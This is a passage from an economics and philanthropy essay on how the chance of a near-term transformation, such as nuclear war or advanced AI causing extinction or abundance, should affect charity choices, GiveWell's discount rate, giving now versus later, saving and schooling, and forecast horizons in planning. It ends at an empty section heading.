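C. S. Lewis (1948) also tries to calm people who fear that the end is near. In *On Living in an Atomic Age*, he tells readers to live as they would have when plague came to London almost every year. They were "already sentenced to death before the atomic bomb was invented", and the bomb only added one more way to die early. If it comes, he writes, they should be working, teaching, bathing the children or playing tennis, not huddled together thinking about bombs.

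When we die matters even though death is certain. If the bomb added one percentage point to the yearly risk of death, someone who could expect to live forty more years would instead expect about 29. Lewis is right that a new disease would bring the same kind of loss, and that worrying does not reduce it.

The comparison with plague fits less well for the work people leave unfinished. Suppose each of eight billion people faces an extra 1% risk of death this year. If these risks are independent, about 80 million people die, but births can replace them and others can finish their work. If the risk comes from a single war that would kill everyone, the expected number of deaths is still 80 million and each person's risk is still 1%. But if that danger continues at 1% a year for a century, there is only a 37% chance that anyone will be left to benefit from research begun today.

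When an end is near, a mother still has the same reason to bathe her children, but a researcher whose cure is a century away no longer has the same reason to continue. This difference does not depend on everyone dying at the same moment, since the characters in James's novel die one at a time and still have nobody to take over from them.

Lewis anticipated the objection that the bomb might destroy civilisation itself. He answered that the universe will run down in any case, so even billions of years of human history would be a brief flicker. An online reader of the essay objected that it matters a great deal whether humanity ends thousands or millions of times sooner. Lewis partly admits this when he says that passengers on a ship certain to sink would still care if the boiler might blow up now.

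Lewis's calm rests more on religion than on the comparison with plague. He thought we could not take love or music seriously if nature were all there is, and he concluded that there is something beyond nature. A reader without that belief can still follow his advice about teaching and tennis, because those activities are good while they last. The advice does not rule out trying to prevent a war. But Lewis held that humanity's survival is worth having only if we can secure it by "honourable and merciful means", and he thought a determination to survive at all costs was more likely than anything else to destroy a nation or a species.

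## Helping people now when a transformation may be near

A transformative event is a change so large that plans made for the old conditions stop working. It would affect different kinds of help very differently, because their benefits arrive at different times. A mosquito net can save a child's life within months, but most of the benefit is the decades the child then lives. Schooling costs money now and raises earnings only once the child has grown up. Pain relief does nearly all its good on the day it is given.

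### Four outcomes

Suppose there is a 50% chance that advanced AI transforms the world ten years from now. In a fifth of those cases it kills everyone, and in the rest it makes the world far richer. The new wealth might reach poor people at once, late, or never.

The table shows what three kinds of help are worth in each outcome. The person whose life is saved has 40 years left. The "long lives" column assumes that she lives another 200 years if abundance reaches her, because abundance brings better medicine.

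| Outcome | Life saved, ordinary lifespans | Life saved, long lives | Pain relief this year | Extra earnings from year 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone dies in year 10 | 10 years | 10 years | Full value | Nothing |
| Abundance reaches the poor | 40 years | 200 years | Full value | Nothing |
| Abundance reaches them late or never | 40 years | 40 years | Full value | Full value |
| No event | 40 years | 40 years | Full value | Full value |
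| Average, if abundance always reaches the poor | 37 years | 101 years | Full value | 50% |
| Average, if it reaches them half the time | 37 years | 69 years | Full value | 70% |

If there is a 10% chance that everyone dies in 10 years, and a person saved today would otherwise live another 40, saving them adds 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 40 = 37 years of life on average. If there is also a 40% chance that they live another 200 years, the average rises to 0.1 × 10 + 0.4 × 200 + 0.5 × 40 = 101 years. Compared with the 40 years expected without a transformation, saving a life is slightly less valuable in the first case and more than twice as valuable in the second.

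Pain relief keeps its full value, while extra earnings lose the most, because people can't spend them if everyone is dead and don't need them if everyone is rich. Assuming abundance always reaches the poor, earnings that start in year 10 matter only if neither happens, so they lose half their value.

### How programmes move apart

An event in the near future could change the ranking of charities that now look about equally good. GiveWell's *Apples, Oranges, and Outcomes* very roughly estimates that $10,000 could double the consumption of about 15 very poor people for a year, correct clubfoot in eight children, or prevent two children from dying of malaria. Clubfoot is a condition present from birth that causes pain and makes walking difficult.

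To compare such different results, GiveWell (2025) assigns each a "moral weight". Doubling one person's consumption for a year counts as 1, preventing a lifetime of disability from clubfoot as 30, and saving the life of a child aged one to four as 127. By these weights, the $10,000 produces 15 units of value through extra consumption, 240 through clubfoot treatment, or 254 through malaria prevention.

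Suppose the clubfoot treatment and the saved lives would each normally bring 50 years of benefit, and abundance always reaches the poor and includes a cure for clubfoot. The treatment matters for 50 years without an event but only 10 with one. That averages 30 years, so its value falls by 40%, to 144 units. The saved children live 46 years on average, so the value of malaria prevention falls by only 8%, to about 234 units. If abundance would let those children live another 200 years, the value of malaria prevention rises to about 540. The extra consumption is still worth 15, because people receive all of it this year.

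This calculation values a life in proportion to the years left, but GiveWell does not. GiveWell assigns a weight of 84 to a newborn and 134 to a five-year-old, although the newborn has more years ahead. A donor who used GiveWell's weights unchanged would not count longer lives as a reason to give more to malaria prevention.

Part of the value of life-saving programmes also comes from later earnings, because children who escape malaria tend to be healthier and more productive adults. In GiveWell's *Progress on Issues We Identified During Top Charities Red Teaming*, these income effects make up 20–30% of the estimated benefits of its top charities. If a quarter of the benefit comes from income and the rest from lives saved, the event in the table reduces the total by about 18% with ordinary lifespans and doubles it with long ones.

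Programmes that raise incomes differ just as much. GiveDirectly, a charity, gives poor households in Africa about $1,000 each. GiveWell's *GiveDirectly’s Cash for Poverty Relief Program* (2024) estimates that in Rwanda this raises a recipient's consumption by 76% in the first year, and that the gains in years two to ten add up to 134% of the first year's gain. About 43% of the benefit to recipients therefore arrives in the first year and the rest by the end of year ten, so an event in year ten would take away almost none of it.

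Deworming is at the other extreme. Any gains in earnings come only after the treated children grow up, so nearly all the gains would come after the transformation. Schooling for a six-year-old is similar, although she may enjoy school and will be able to read long before she earns anything.

A programme that holds its value may still be a worse choice than one that loses some. GiveWell estimated that cash transfers were 30–40% as cost-effective as the other grants it could make with its next dollar. Those grants would have to lose at least 60% of their value before cash overtook them, and in the example above a typical life-saving charity lost only 18%.

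### GiveWell's discount rate

GiveWell does not estimate separate outcomes like those in the table. Instead, part of its 4% discount rate for gains in income allows for upheaval. GiveWell (2020) breaks the rate into three parts:

- 1.7 points because recipients will probably be richer later
- 1.4 points for "temporal uncertainty", the chance that some large change prevents the benefit from arriving
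- 0.9 points because early income brings other benefits that build up over time, such as better nutrition

The discount rate includes nothing for impatience. The examples given of large changes are catastrophe, political instability and major changes in economic structure, which would include both the extinction and the abundance in the table. The figures are partly guesses. One of the two researchers who worked on the rate recommended 4%, while the other preferred 6% but thought 4% reasonable.

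A temporal uncertainty of 1.4% a year implies a 13% chance that upheaval removes a benefit due in ten years, rising to 50% only after about fifty years. Anyone who sees a 50% chance of a transformation within ten years would need about 7% a year for that risk alone, which would bring the total rate to nearly 10%.

Critics raised this objection in 2022, when some forecasters gave even odds of transformative AI by 2040 and others by 2059. Those dates imply yearly chances of about 3.8% and 1.9%. Adding an allowance for other dangers and the rest of GiveWell's discount rate brings the total to roughly 7% or 5%. On GiveWell's assumptions about when the earnings arrive, deworming loses 45% of its value at the 7% rate and 19% at the 5% rate.

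Joshi, of the charity-research group SoGive, varied the discount rate in a copy of GiveWell's model. Raising it from 4% to 10% reduced the estimated cost-effectiveness of malaria nets by about 14%, of cash transfers by 11% and of the four deworming charities by 64–68%. A large error in the discount rate therefore matters much less for a donor who funds nets than for one who funds deworming.

Joshi's own rough estimate of temporal uncertainty was 2.3% a year: 1 percentage point for pandemics, 0.5 for nuclear weapons, 0.5 for other conflict, 0.1 for AI and 0.2 for everything else. The AI figure is low because it covers only extinction, which Joshi put at 10% over a century. For a programme that raises incomes, the AI figure should also include the chance that AI makes the extra income unnecessary.

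GiveWell then commissioned a review from the research group Rethink Priorities. Kudymowa and Hu's *A review of GiveWell's discount rate* (2023) suggested a total of 4.3%, mainly because they expected faster economic growth. They kept the 1.4 points for temporal uncertainty, but said they had spent little time on this component and had low confidence in the result. The 1.4 points seemed roughly in line with other organisations' figures, though most of those were lower. Open Philanthropy, for example, used 0.225% a year for horizons beyond 25 years.

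That comparison gives little support to the 1.4 points, because Open Philanthropy's figure was a hazard rate for extinction, while GiveWell's covers anything that stops a benefit from arriving. The yearly chance of a major economic change could be many times the chance of extinction.

GiveWell's headline discount rate still appears to be 4%. In January 2026, *Evaluation 1 (brief) of "A review of GiveWell's discount rate"* (2026) recommended raising it to 4.3%, while stressing the enormous uncertainty about the figures behind it. GiveWell treats health differently from income. Its 2020 note did not discount deaths averted. According to Kudymowa and Hu, it discounts health benefits only for temporal uncertainty. Its 2025 explanation of moral weights likewise discounts later years of disability to account for changes that might make a programme ineffective. Practice has varied between models,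 since Joshi found a 0.5% rate for future averted deaths in the model of one vaccination charity.

GiveWell's 4% discount rate is also higher than it looks beside other organisations' rates, because it applies to percentage increases in consumption, while most economists discount amounts of money. If a worker's income grows by 3% a year, a 10% pay rise is worth more dollars each year, so its value falls more slowly than that of a fixed $100. *Evaluation Summary and Metrics* (Kuruc, Jamison and colleagues, 2026) reports that 4% on percentage increases is equivalent to more than 7% on fixed amounts.

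If GiveWell raised its allowance for temporal uncertainty and applied the higher figure to every benefit, it would create a new problem. Abundance would make extra income less useful, but it would not take away the years of life gained by a child whom a net saved. At the odds in the table, a benefit due after year 10 has a 10% chance of disappearing if it is a year of life and up to a 50% chance if it is a year of extra income. Clubfoot treatment is like income if AI leads to a cure, and like life if it does not. No single rate can represent these differences, so it would be better to ask which outcomes would make each programme useless.

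### Fast and slow programmes

Supplying painkillers does its good within a year or so, while schooling produces benefits for decades. If slow programmes like schooling lose value when an event is near, donors might shift money towards fast ones like supplying painkillers.

The best slow programmes usually do more good in total than fast ones, so an event that would end their benefits has to be quite likely before fast programmes become the better choice. Suppose a fast programme produces 5 units of benefit this year and nothing afterwards, while a slow one at the same price produces 1 unit a year for twenty years. Without such an event, the slow programme is four times as good. If the event is certain to happen after five years, the two are equal. If the chance of the event is 7% a year, the slow programme still produces about 11 units on average, more than twice as much as the fast one.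 The fast programme is better only if the yearly chance is above about 20%.

A 50% chance of a transformation within ten years would therefore change a donor's choice between programmes that were already close in value, but would not justify abandoning slow programmes in general. A large funder has a stronger case for a modest shift towards fast programmes, because it uses up the best slow opportunities as it spends more on them, and the next ones may be only slightly better than the best fast ones.

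A funder might also get warning that an event was a year away. It should then stop paying for benefits that would arrive later and spend whatever it could on fast programmes. That would be hard without preparation, because charities need staff and supplies to help more people, so planning in advance could be worthwhile even though the warning may never come. But a funder that was sure of a transformation next year might do more good by trying to influence it, for example by helping governments prepare, than by paying for fast programmes such as a year's supply of painkillers.

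Conrad (2026) argues in *Non-AI Grantmakers Should Be Pricing In AGI Timelines More Than We Are* that funders outside AI are doing too little of this preparation, and is about 70% confident that some version of the claim is true. Conrad makes grants for alternatives to animal protein, a slow programme in this sense.

### Giving now or later

A donor can also choose when to give. Suppose she can give $10,000 to a charity today or invest it at 5% a year and give about $16,300 in ten years. If the same help costs no more by then and poor people need it just as much, waiting lets her do 63% more good.

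The event in the table changes this. If abundance always reaches the poor, there is a 50% chance that her later gift will be useless, either because everyone is dead or because nobody needs it. On average, it then does as much good as $8,150 given today, so she should give now. If abundance reaches the poor only half the time, the chance that her gift will be useless falls to 30%. It then does as much good on average as about $11,400 given today, so waiting is better. Giving now is the better choice whenever the chance that a later gift will be useless is above 39%.

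Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has cited AI as a reason to give sooner. Its *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (July 2026) raised the year's commitment from $175 million. It says that transformative AI, if people handle it safely, could make the world much richer and reduce the need for giving to global health. The more likely or the sooner such a change is, then, the more reason there is to spend a fixed sum faster.

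But AI was only a secondary reason. The main one was that Coefficient Giving expected much more money for global health in the coming years, from its main funder, Good Ventures, and from other donors. When money is scarce, donors can fund only the most cost-effective programmes, and as more arrives they move on to less cost-effective ones. If a large sum is due next year, an extra dollar does more good this year than next, whether or not AI changes anything. Spending early also gives charities time to hire staff and expand before the larger sums arrive. A third reason was that Good Ventures has long preferred to spend faster.

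Along with the increase, Coefficient Giving lowered its standard and now accepts health programmes that cost up to about $100 for each year of healthy life they save, roughly twice the previous limit. It also calls the $1 billion a one-off surge and warns that the expected money may never arrive, because much of it depends on the value of very volatile assets.

GiveWell does not list AI among its reasons for growing. *Scaling Our Impact, With Support From a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026) cites a larger research team, bigger grants, cuts in foreign aid and the prospect of new donors. GiveWell also lowered its funding threshold from eight times the value of its benchmark to six. In later advice to donors, GiveWell (2026) plans at least $2.5 billion in new malaria funding from 2027 to 2032. An organisation that expected AI to end malaria by 2030 would be unlikely to make that plan. However, much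 of the money would save lives within a year or two of being spent, so it would do good even if a transformation followed.

### If abundance comes late or never

The argument for giving early assumes that poor people will soon share in the new wealth, which is far from certain. Coefficient Giving itself invited proposals in 2026 for work on global health in a world that AI has transformed. In the call, Mousa, a programme officer there, describes four possibilities:

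- AI compresses decades of medical progress into a few years, and the difficulty shifts from discovering treatments to approving and distributing them.
- AI speeds up some stages of research, such as designing molecules, but leaves clinical trials and manufacturing almost as slow as before.
- Explosive growth makes it technically possible to end poverty quickly, but nothing guarantees that the poor receive a share.
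- Automation removes the factory and service jobs through which poor countries have traditionally grown richer.

Rethink Priorities' *What Do Increasing AI Capabilities Mean For Global Health and Development?* (2026) finds AI most promising against disease, heat and poor harvests. It could help design vaccines, read scans where there are no specialists and improve weather forecasts for farmers. But a diagnosis is of little use without trained staff, medicines and a working supply chain. Drug companies may also keep working on the diseases of rich countries. Neglected tropical diseases account for roughly 12% of the world's disease burden but receive less than 1% of research spending.

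Other effects could leave poor countries worse off. Automation in rich countries could remove the advantage of low wages, which helped countries such as South Korea to industrialise. Rethink Priorities also warns that rulers who no longer need their people's labour have less reason to educate or listen to them, and that AI makes it cheaper to watch and control them. These effects are plausible but have not been measured.

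Extra earnings keep much of their value if abundance spreads slowly. If the earnings start in year 10 and last forty years, and abundance reaches the poor fifteen years after the transformation instead of immediately, the expected loss is 35% instead of 50%. The discount rate therefore depends on when the programme's recipients no longer need its benefits, and a rate based on when the technology first appears would be too high.

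If abundance never reaches the people they serve, programmes that raise incomes can do more or less good than expected. An extra $100 does more good for a family that has lost its factory wages, but schooling that prepared a child for the factory job does less, because the job no longer exists. The "full value" in the table's third row is a compromise between these cases, probably too low for cash that arrives after the transformation and too high for vocational training.

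Some projects are valuable mainly if the transformation happens. A network for running clinical trials in West Africa might be only moderately useful in ordinary times, but if AI produced hundreds of promising drugs in a few years, it could determine how soon African patients received them. The network would take years to build, so someone has to start before the drugs exist. Mousa's call is for work of this kind, including preparation that would make abundance more likely to reach the poor. Money spent on these projects achieves nothing if everyone dies and may achieve little if no transformation comes, so they are a bet on AI transforming the world and people surviving.

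### Uncertain forecasts and very long lives

A donor may reasonably distrust every forecast of when AI will transform the world, but ignoring them all means acting as if the chance were zero, which is itself a very confident forecast. She can check how much her choice depends on the probability she assumes. If a fifth of transformations would kill everyone, and she lowers the chance of one in year 10 from 50% to 10%, then extra earnings from that year on lose at most 10% of their value, down from 50%. The expected gain from saving a life rises only from 37 years to 39.4. The forecast therefore matters a great deal if she is choosing between deworming and cash, but very little if she wants to save lives and assumes ordinary lifespans.

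The forecast matters again if people could live very long lives. Of the 101 years in the table, 80 come from the outcome in which people survive the event and live for another 200 years. Someone with no confidence in that outcome should ignore the figure. If extra years add less value to an already long life, at the rate Bostrom assumed in his timing model, the event makes saving a life about 85% more valuable rather than 150%. That is still a large increase, but it depends entirely on a medical advance that nobody has yet made.

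A possible transformation could also change whose lives seem most worth saving. Without one, saving a 70-year-old would add, say, 12 years of life, and saving a small child would add 50. At the table's odds, and if abundance gave 200 more years to everyone it reached, saving the 70-year-old would add 87 years on average and saving the child 106. The gap narrows because both would probably still be alive when abundance arrived in year 10. An 80-year-old with eight years left would gain nothing from it unless a donor could also pay for treatment that kept her alive two years longer.

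## How people save, study and invest when they expect a shorter future

Most people decide how long to stay at school and how much to save without calculating how a shorter future should change those decisions. In theory, people who expect a shorter future should invest less in anything that takes decades to pay off. Suppose a year of study costs a student £10,000 in lost wages and raises her later pay by £1,000 a year. At a 3% discount rate, the extra pay is worth about £23,000 today if she works for 40 years, but only £8,600 if she works for ten. The year is worth its cost only if she expects to work for at least 12 years.

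The theory's predictions about saving are less clear. In Yaari's model, a person with no heirs and no annuity saves less when death is more likely. But someone who expects a longer life may expect more healthy years of work, and so need to save less. Others save mainly to pay for schooling or a business because they can't borrow, and these investments are worth more to someone who lives longer.

It is hard to test how expecting a shorter life affects saving and schooling, because people who expect to die young are often also ill or poor, which affects both directly. Researchers therefore look for events that changed some people's life expectancy but left the rest of their circumstances much the same.

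### Schooling and a shorter life

Huntington's disease comes close to an experiment on how life expectancy affects these choices. It is a fatal disorder of the nervous system, and each child of an affected parent has a 50% chance of inheriting the mutation that causes it. *Limited Life Expectancy, Human Capital and Health Investments* (Oster, Shoulson and Dorsey, 2013) compared people who started with the same risk, some of whom turned out to have the disease. Those with the mutation completed less education and job training. The estimated elasticity of college attendance was about 1.0, which means that a person whose life expectancy is 10% shorter is about 10% less likely to go to college.

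Early symptoms could also make study harder for carriers, which would make the effect of a shorter horizon look larger than it is. Studying maternal deaths avoids this problem, because the danger comes after a girl has left school. In *Life Expectancy and Human Capital Investments*, Jayachandran and Lleras-Muney studied Sri Lanka between 1946 and 1953, when the government opened clinics, trained midwives and ran free ambulances. Deaths in childbirth fell from 1.8 to 0.5 per 100 live births. With an average of five births, a woman's lifetime risk of dying this way fell from about 9% to about 2.5%.

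The study tested whether girls' schooling rose more than boys' in the districts where maternal deaths fell most. Comparing girls with boys removes the effect of anything that helped all children in a district, such as a new school. The fall in deaths added 1.5 years to a girl's expected life between the ages of 15 and 65. It also raised girls' literacy by one percentage point and their schooling by 0.17 years, or about 4%. Each extra year of expected life therefore added about 0.11 years of school.

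These estimates assume that parents noticed the change and revised their expectations for their daughters. Jayachandran and Lleras-Muney had no record of what parents believed, but they think families were unlikely to miss the near-disappearance of such a large and visible risk. Girls might also have stayed at school because their own mothers were more likely to survive, but the number of orphans fell too little to explain the result.

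Researchers in Malawi did ask people what they believed. The government began to offer free drug treatment for AIDS in 2004, and it reached rural clinics in the survey areas shortly before 2008. Baranov and Kohler's *The Impact of AIDS Treatment on Savings and Human Capital Investment* uses surveys of the same villagers in 2006, 2008 and 2010 to compare those who lived near a treatment clinic with those who lived further away, before and after the drugs arrived.

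The average distance to a clinic was about nine kilometres. For people who lived six kilometres closer than that, the arrival of treatment raised the chance of having any savings by ten percentage points, from about 20%. Their children gained 0.3 years of schooling. These households spent more on education, but not on clothing or on seed and fertiliser, which pay off within a season. This pattern fits a longer planning horizon better than a general rise in income, and reported earnings did not change.

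The effects were about as large among people who did not have HIV. Treatment could not have made them healthier, but it made a future infection less dangerous. Living six kilometres closer added about six years to the life expectancy implied by people's own answers. Baranov and Kohler compared sons with daughters, who gained different amounts of expected life, and estimated that each extra year of a child's life expectancy added 0.1 years of schooling. That is almost the same as the Sri Lankan figure, which comes from a different disease and half-century.

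The saving result is less secure. The survey did not ask about savings before 2006, so Baranov and Kohler had to estimate earlier savings from earnings and other information to check whether savings were already growing faster in households near the clinics. They found no sign of this. However, households near the clinics were more likely to have a metal roof and a mobile phone from the start. The results held up after allowing for both, but other differences may remain. Baranov and Kohler also acknowledge that relief from worry about AIDS may have made people more productive.

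Expecting a longer life can also give people more reason to look after their health. Jayachandran and Lleras-Muney cite Emily Oster's finding that people took more care to avoid HIV where other causes of death, such as malaria and childbirth, were less common.

### Mistaken beliefs about survival

People act on the lifespan they expect, which can be far from accurate. Before treatment arrived, the Malawian interviewers asked people to show their chance of dying within five years by moving up to ten beans from one plate to another. The average answer was 39%, but the true figure for people aged 35 to 40 was about 10%. If the risk stayed constant, someone facing a 39% chance would live about 10 more years on average, compared with about 47 for someone facing a 10% chance. The villagers had been attending a median of three funerals a month, which probably made death seem closer than it was.

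Americans make smaller mistakes. Heimer, Myrseth and Schoenle (2019), in *YOLO*, found that the young underestimate their chances of survival and the old overestimate theirs. When they put these beliefs into a standard model of lifetime saving, young people saved 26% less than they would have knowing the true odds, and retirees spent their savings 27% more slowly. The model also fitted data on actual spending much better with these beliefs than with the true odds.

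The survey covered nearly 5,000 people at six ages between 28 and 78. According to Heimer and colleagues, young people gave a lot of weight to rare events such as plane crashes, while older people thought more about their health and ordinary ageing. Giving half of the respondents the actuarial figures made little difference to their answers. People who made larger errors in estimating their survival were more likely to save nothing, after allowing for income and education. This link was at least as strong as the link between financial knowledge and saving.

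The 26% comes from a model that takes people's stated odds of survival literally, and there is some reason not to. Women aged 28 expected to live to 84 on average, two years less than the actuarial figure of 86. Yet young people's estimates of their chances of surviving the next few years were too low by as much as seven percentage points. A woman of 28 who faced an extra 5% risk of death every year could not expect to reach 50. The answers about short periods may partly reflect the difficulty of judging small risks, so taking them literally may overstate how much fear of early death holds back saving.

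### Fear of nuclear war

Unlike an individual death, a war that kills everyone leaves no children to inherit, so the prospect of one should discourage saving even among people who save for their families. The economist Joel Slemrod spent a decade looking for this effect. In *Post-War Capital Accumulation and the Threat of Nuclear War*, Slemrod (1982) compared the American saving rate with a measure of the danger, the clock in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, whose editors move its hands closer to midnight when they think the threat has grown. He did not regard those tests as conclusive.

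Slemrod's *Saving and the Fear of Nuclear War* (1986) re-examined the American figures using several measures of fear. Higher fear on two of them was associated with significantly lower private saving after 1948. But one country's history contains few separate episodes of nuclear fear, and many other influences on saving changed over the same years.

*Fear of Nuclear War and Intercountry Differences in the Rate of Saving* (Slemrod, 1988) then compared twenty rich countries. Gallup had asked people in each to rate the chance of a world war in the next ten years on a scale from 0 to 10. Between 1981 and 1984, an average of 54.5% of Americans who gave an opinion put the chance at 50% or more, the highest share of any country in the comparison. Americans' net private saving was also low, at 9.6%.

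After allowing for income growth, the age of the population, pensions and work among older men, Slemrod found that a saving rate 4.1 percentage points lower went with each extra ten points in the share of people who were fearful. The result held when he left out the United States. But he had given larger countries more weight. When he weighted all countries equally, the estimate fell to 2.2 points with a standard error of 2.0, so the relationship could easily be chance. Sweden saved 9.5%, almost exactly as little as the United States, though only 30% of its people were fearful.

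The estimate is also too large to come from the fearful people alone. Net private saving in the twenty countries averaged about 15%. If another tenth of the population, with average incomes, became fearful and stopped saving completely, the national rate would fall by only 1.5 points. For it to fall by the estimated 4.1 points, they would have to spend about 26% more than they earned. Either the poll results also reflected milder fear among everyone else, or countries with fearful populations differed in some other way that lowered saving. Slemrod notes that "world war" may not have meant a nuclear war in every language.

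Data on individuals avoid some of these problems because they allow comparisons between people in the same country. Russett and Slemrod (1992), in *Diminished Expectations of Nuclear War and Increased Personal Savings*, found that people who feared war more were less likely to be saving and more likely to be drawing down their savings. They also planned to save less. The link remained after Russett and Slemrod controlled for many economic, demographic and psychological characteristics, so it does not seem to exist simply because poor or anxious people both worry more and save less. But fear of war was not randomly assigned, as inheriting Huntington's disease is, so an unmeasured trait could still explain both the fear and the lower saving.

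The American poll also suggests that people do not fully act on such fears. A person who thought she had an even chance of dying in a war within ten years would have to add about seven percentage points to her discount rate, which would make few long-term savings worthwhile. More than half of Americans with an opinion saw at least an even chance of war, yet the country still saved nearly a tenth of its income.

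### AI and long-term interest rates

Researchers can use financial markets to study beliefs without asking anyone. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) argue in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* that real interest rates (rates after inflation) would be high if investors expected advanced AI soon, whether they expected it to make everyone rich or to kill everyone.

People have less reason to save and more reason to borrow if they expect to be much richer in twenty years, or if they expect to be dead by then and unable to use their savings. Either expectation raises interest rates, because fewer people want to lend and more want to borrow. In the Ramsey formula for the interest rate, r = δ + ηg, a boom raises the growth rate g, and a danger of extinction raises δ, the rate at which people discount future wellbeing.

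Chow and colleagues first made the argument in January 2023, when real interest rates on 30- to 50-year loans were low. They concluded that either markets were right and transformative AI was unlikely within 30 to 50 years, or markets were badly underestimating how soon it would come and anyone who knew better could profit.

How much a low interest rate rules out depends on how likely investors would have to think the event is before the rate rose. The table uses the Ramsey formula with a δ of 1%, an η of 1 and ordinary growth of 2% a year. In a boom, growth rises to 10% a year from year 20. As in Weitzman's work on uncertain discount rates, the calculation averages the value of a future pound across the possible outcomes.

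| What investors expect in year 20 | Real rate on a 10-year loan | Real rate on a 30-year loan |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing unusual | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| A certain boom | 3.0% | 5.7% |
| A 50% chance of a boom | 3.0% | 4.1% |
| A 20% chance of a boom | 3.0% | 3.4% |
| A 50% chance of extinction | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| A 20% chance of extinction | 3.0% | 3.7% |

If investors confidently expected either outcome, the 30-year rate would clearly reflect it. A 20% chance of a boom, however, adds only 0.4 percentage points, because a pound repaid without a boom is worth much more to the lender than one repaid after a boom, and so dominates the average. Changes in government borrowing or expected inflation could easily hide a change that small. Low long-term rates are therefore good evidence that investors were not confident of a transformation, but only weak evidence that they dismissed the possibility.

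Fear of stagnation can also offset the effect of an expected boom on interest rates. If investors give a 20% chance to the boom and a 10% chance to thirty years without growth, the 30-year rate in the same calculation is 3.1%, almost the same as if they expected neither.

### Objections to reading beliefs from rates

The argument works only if enough money belongs to people who have thought about advanced AI and act on their conclusions. If only a few traders hold the belief, they may have too little money to move the price of government debt. They may also have little to gain from trying. A trader who expects a boom can bet that long-term rates will rise, but the bet makes money only once other investors agree, which may take years, and nobody can collect if AI kills everyone.

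Someone who expects extinction could borrow heavily and spend the money now. But most people can't borrow much without collateral, and a borrower who turns out to be wrong has to repay the loan. A cautious person who gives extinction a 30% chance might reasonably plan for the other 70% and keep paying into a pension.

Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) questions the link between economic growth and interest rates. Growth can mean more of the goods people already buy, so that an extra pound matters less to them later, but it can also mean new goods that no amount of money buys today. If AI led to an expensive treatment for ageing, a pound might be worth more in twenty years than now, and people who expected the treatment would save for it, pushing interest rates down.

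Expecting AI could also make people save more while interest rates rise. Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, models an economy in which a household's share of the gains from AI depends on its wealth when the technology arrives. Households compete to build up wealth beforehand, so they accept lower returns from productive investment. When shares are proportional to wealth, one-year interest rates rise to between 10% and 16%, compared with about 3% without the competition. These figures depend on an assumption about who will receive the gains, which nobody can yet check.

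We therefore couldn't tell from high interest rates whether people were saving less because they expected to become rich or die, or saving more to secure a share. We also can't tell from the low rates of January 2023 what investors believe in late 2026, after nearly four years of rapid progress in AI.

### Changing personal plans because of AI

The studies of schooling give a rough idea of how people might respond if they took a forecast of disaster as seriously as a medical diagnosis. If a student with 60 years left to live comes to believe there is a 20% chance that everyone will die in ten years, her life expectancy falls by about 17%, to 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 60 = 50 years. If the Huntington's elasticity of 1.0 applied, college attendance among such students would fall from, say, 60% to about 50%.

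The real response would probably be smaller. Families with Huntington's disease have watched a parent fall ill, and Malawian villagers knew neighbours who had died of AIDS. People who hear a forecast about AI have seen nothing comparable. The nuclear polls also suggest that people can report a high chance of catastrophe while saving much as before.

A forecast of abundance could affect study and saving differently. A student who expects to live for centuries has more years in which to use a degree, but she may think that AI will do the work it trains her for. Sri Lanka and Malawi are a poor guide to her choice, because longer lives there did not make schooling obsolete. She might also leave university for a reason unrelated to a transformation, such as fewer junior openings in her field.

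Stories about people who stop paying into a pension, leave a course or put off having children because of AI do not show which of these reasons mattered. They show that some people make such changes, but not how many, and someone who already wanted to leave a course may give AI as the explanation. A one-time survey of people's fears and savings would have the same weakness as the work on nuclear war. Better evidence would come from following the same people as their forecasts changed, as in the Malawian survey, and asking them separately about their jobs, incomes and chances of being alive.

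## Choosing a first step without knowing the horizon

A student whose extra year of study pays off after 12 years of work can enrol without knowing whether she will work for 20 years or 40. She only has to choose a first step now and can revise the rest of her plan later. Similarly, people with different estimates of how long the future will last may still agree about what to do this year.

### When later events cannot change the first decision

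Operations research, the mathematical study of practical planning, has a precise version of this idea. Harvey Wagner and Thomson Whitin worked out an early case in their 1958 paper *Dynamic Version of the Economic Lot Size Model*, about how much stock a firm should order and when.

Suppose a shop pays £100 for each delivery and £1 a month to store each unit. It expects to sell 40 units in month 1, 30 in month 2 and 120 in month 3. Storing the 120 units for even one month would cost £120, more than a new delivery, so the shop should take a delivery in month 3 whatever happens afterwards. It has no reason to have stock left when that delivery arrives, so the first order only has to cover months 1 and 2. That order should be for 70 units, because storing 30 of them for a month costs £30, less than a second delivery.

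The first order would be 70 whether sales in month 4 were zero or a million. *Comments on “Dynamic Version of the Economic Lot Size Model”* (Wagner, 2004) describes a firm planning for 50 periods. If a plan for the first five periods alone has the firm ordering in period 5, then its best orders in periods 1 to 4 do not depend on demand in periods 6 to 50.

Bès and Sethi developed a general theory of the idea in *Concepts of Forecast and Decision Horizons* (1988). A forecast horizon is a date beyond which no information can change the best first decision. The shop's forecast horizon is the end of month 3.

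These horizons are often short. In *Infinite Horizon Production Planning in Time-varying Systems*, Smith and Zhang (1998) studied a firm that produces indefinitely and whose cost of making each extra unit rises with output. They proved that the firm needs to look only slightly further ahead than the longest time a unit could be worth storing. In their examples this was between 1 and 20 days. In *Minimal Forecast Horizons and a New Planning Procedure*, Federgruen and Tzur found that the forecast usually had to cover only a small number of orders, and that cases with no such horizon were fairly rare.

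Garcia and Smith (1997), in *Forecast Horizons for Production Planning with Stochastic Demand*, show how to find the horizon. The planner picks a date and works out the best first decision twice, once assuming no demand after that date and once assuming the highest possible demand from then on. If the two answers match, no possible demand after that date can change the decision. If they differ, the planner tries a later date. The method works because higher demand later never makes it better to produce less now.

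Planners in other fields can similarly ask whether they would take the same first step if everything ended in year 50 as they would if a vast future followed. A donor choosing between funding a search for asteroids and buying bednets would not. On Greaves and MacAskill's figures, the asteroid search saves far more lives per dollar than bednets if 10²⁴ people are still to come, but far fewer if only 10¹⁴ are. The donor can't settle the choice by planning only up to a certain date, because what comes after that date can always reverse the answer.

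The research also comes mostly from settings where the effects of a decision fade, for example because stock runs out or machines wear out. Extinction is permanent, so those settings differ from this one. *Forecast, Solution, and Rolling Horizons in Operations Management Problems* classifies more than 200 papers, most of them about inventory, production, capacity, warehouses and machine replacement.

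### Long and short plans that start alike

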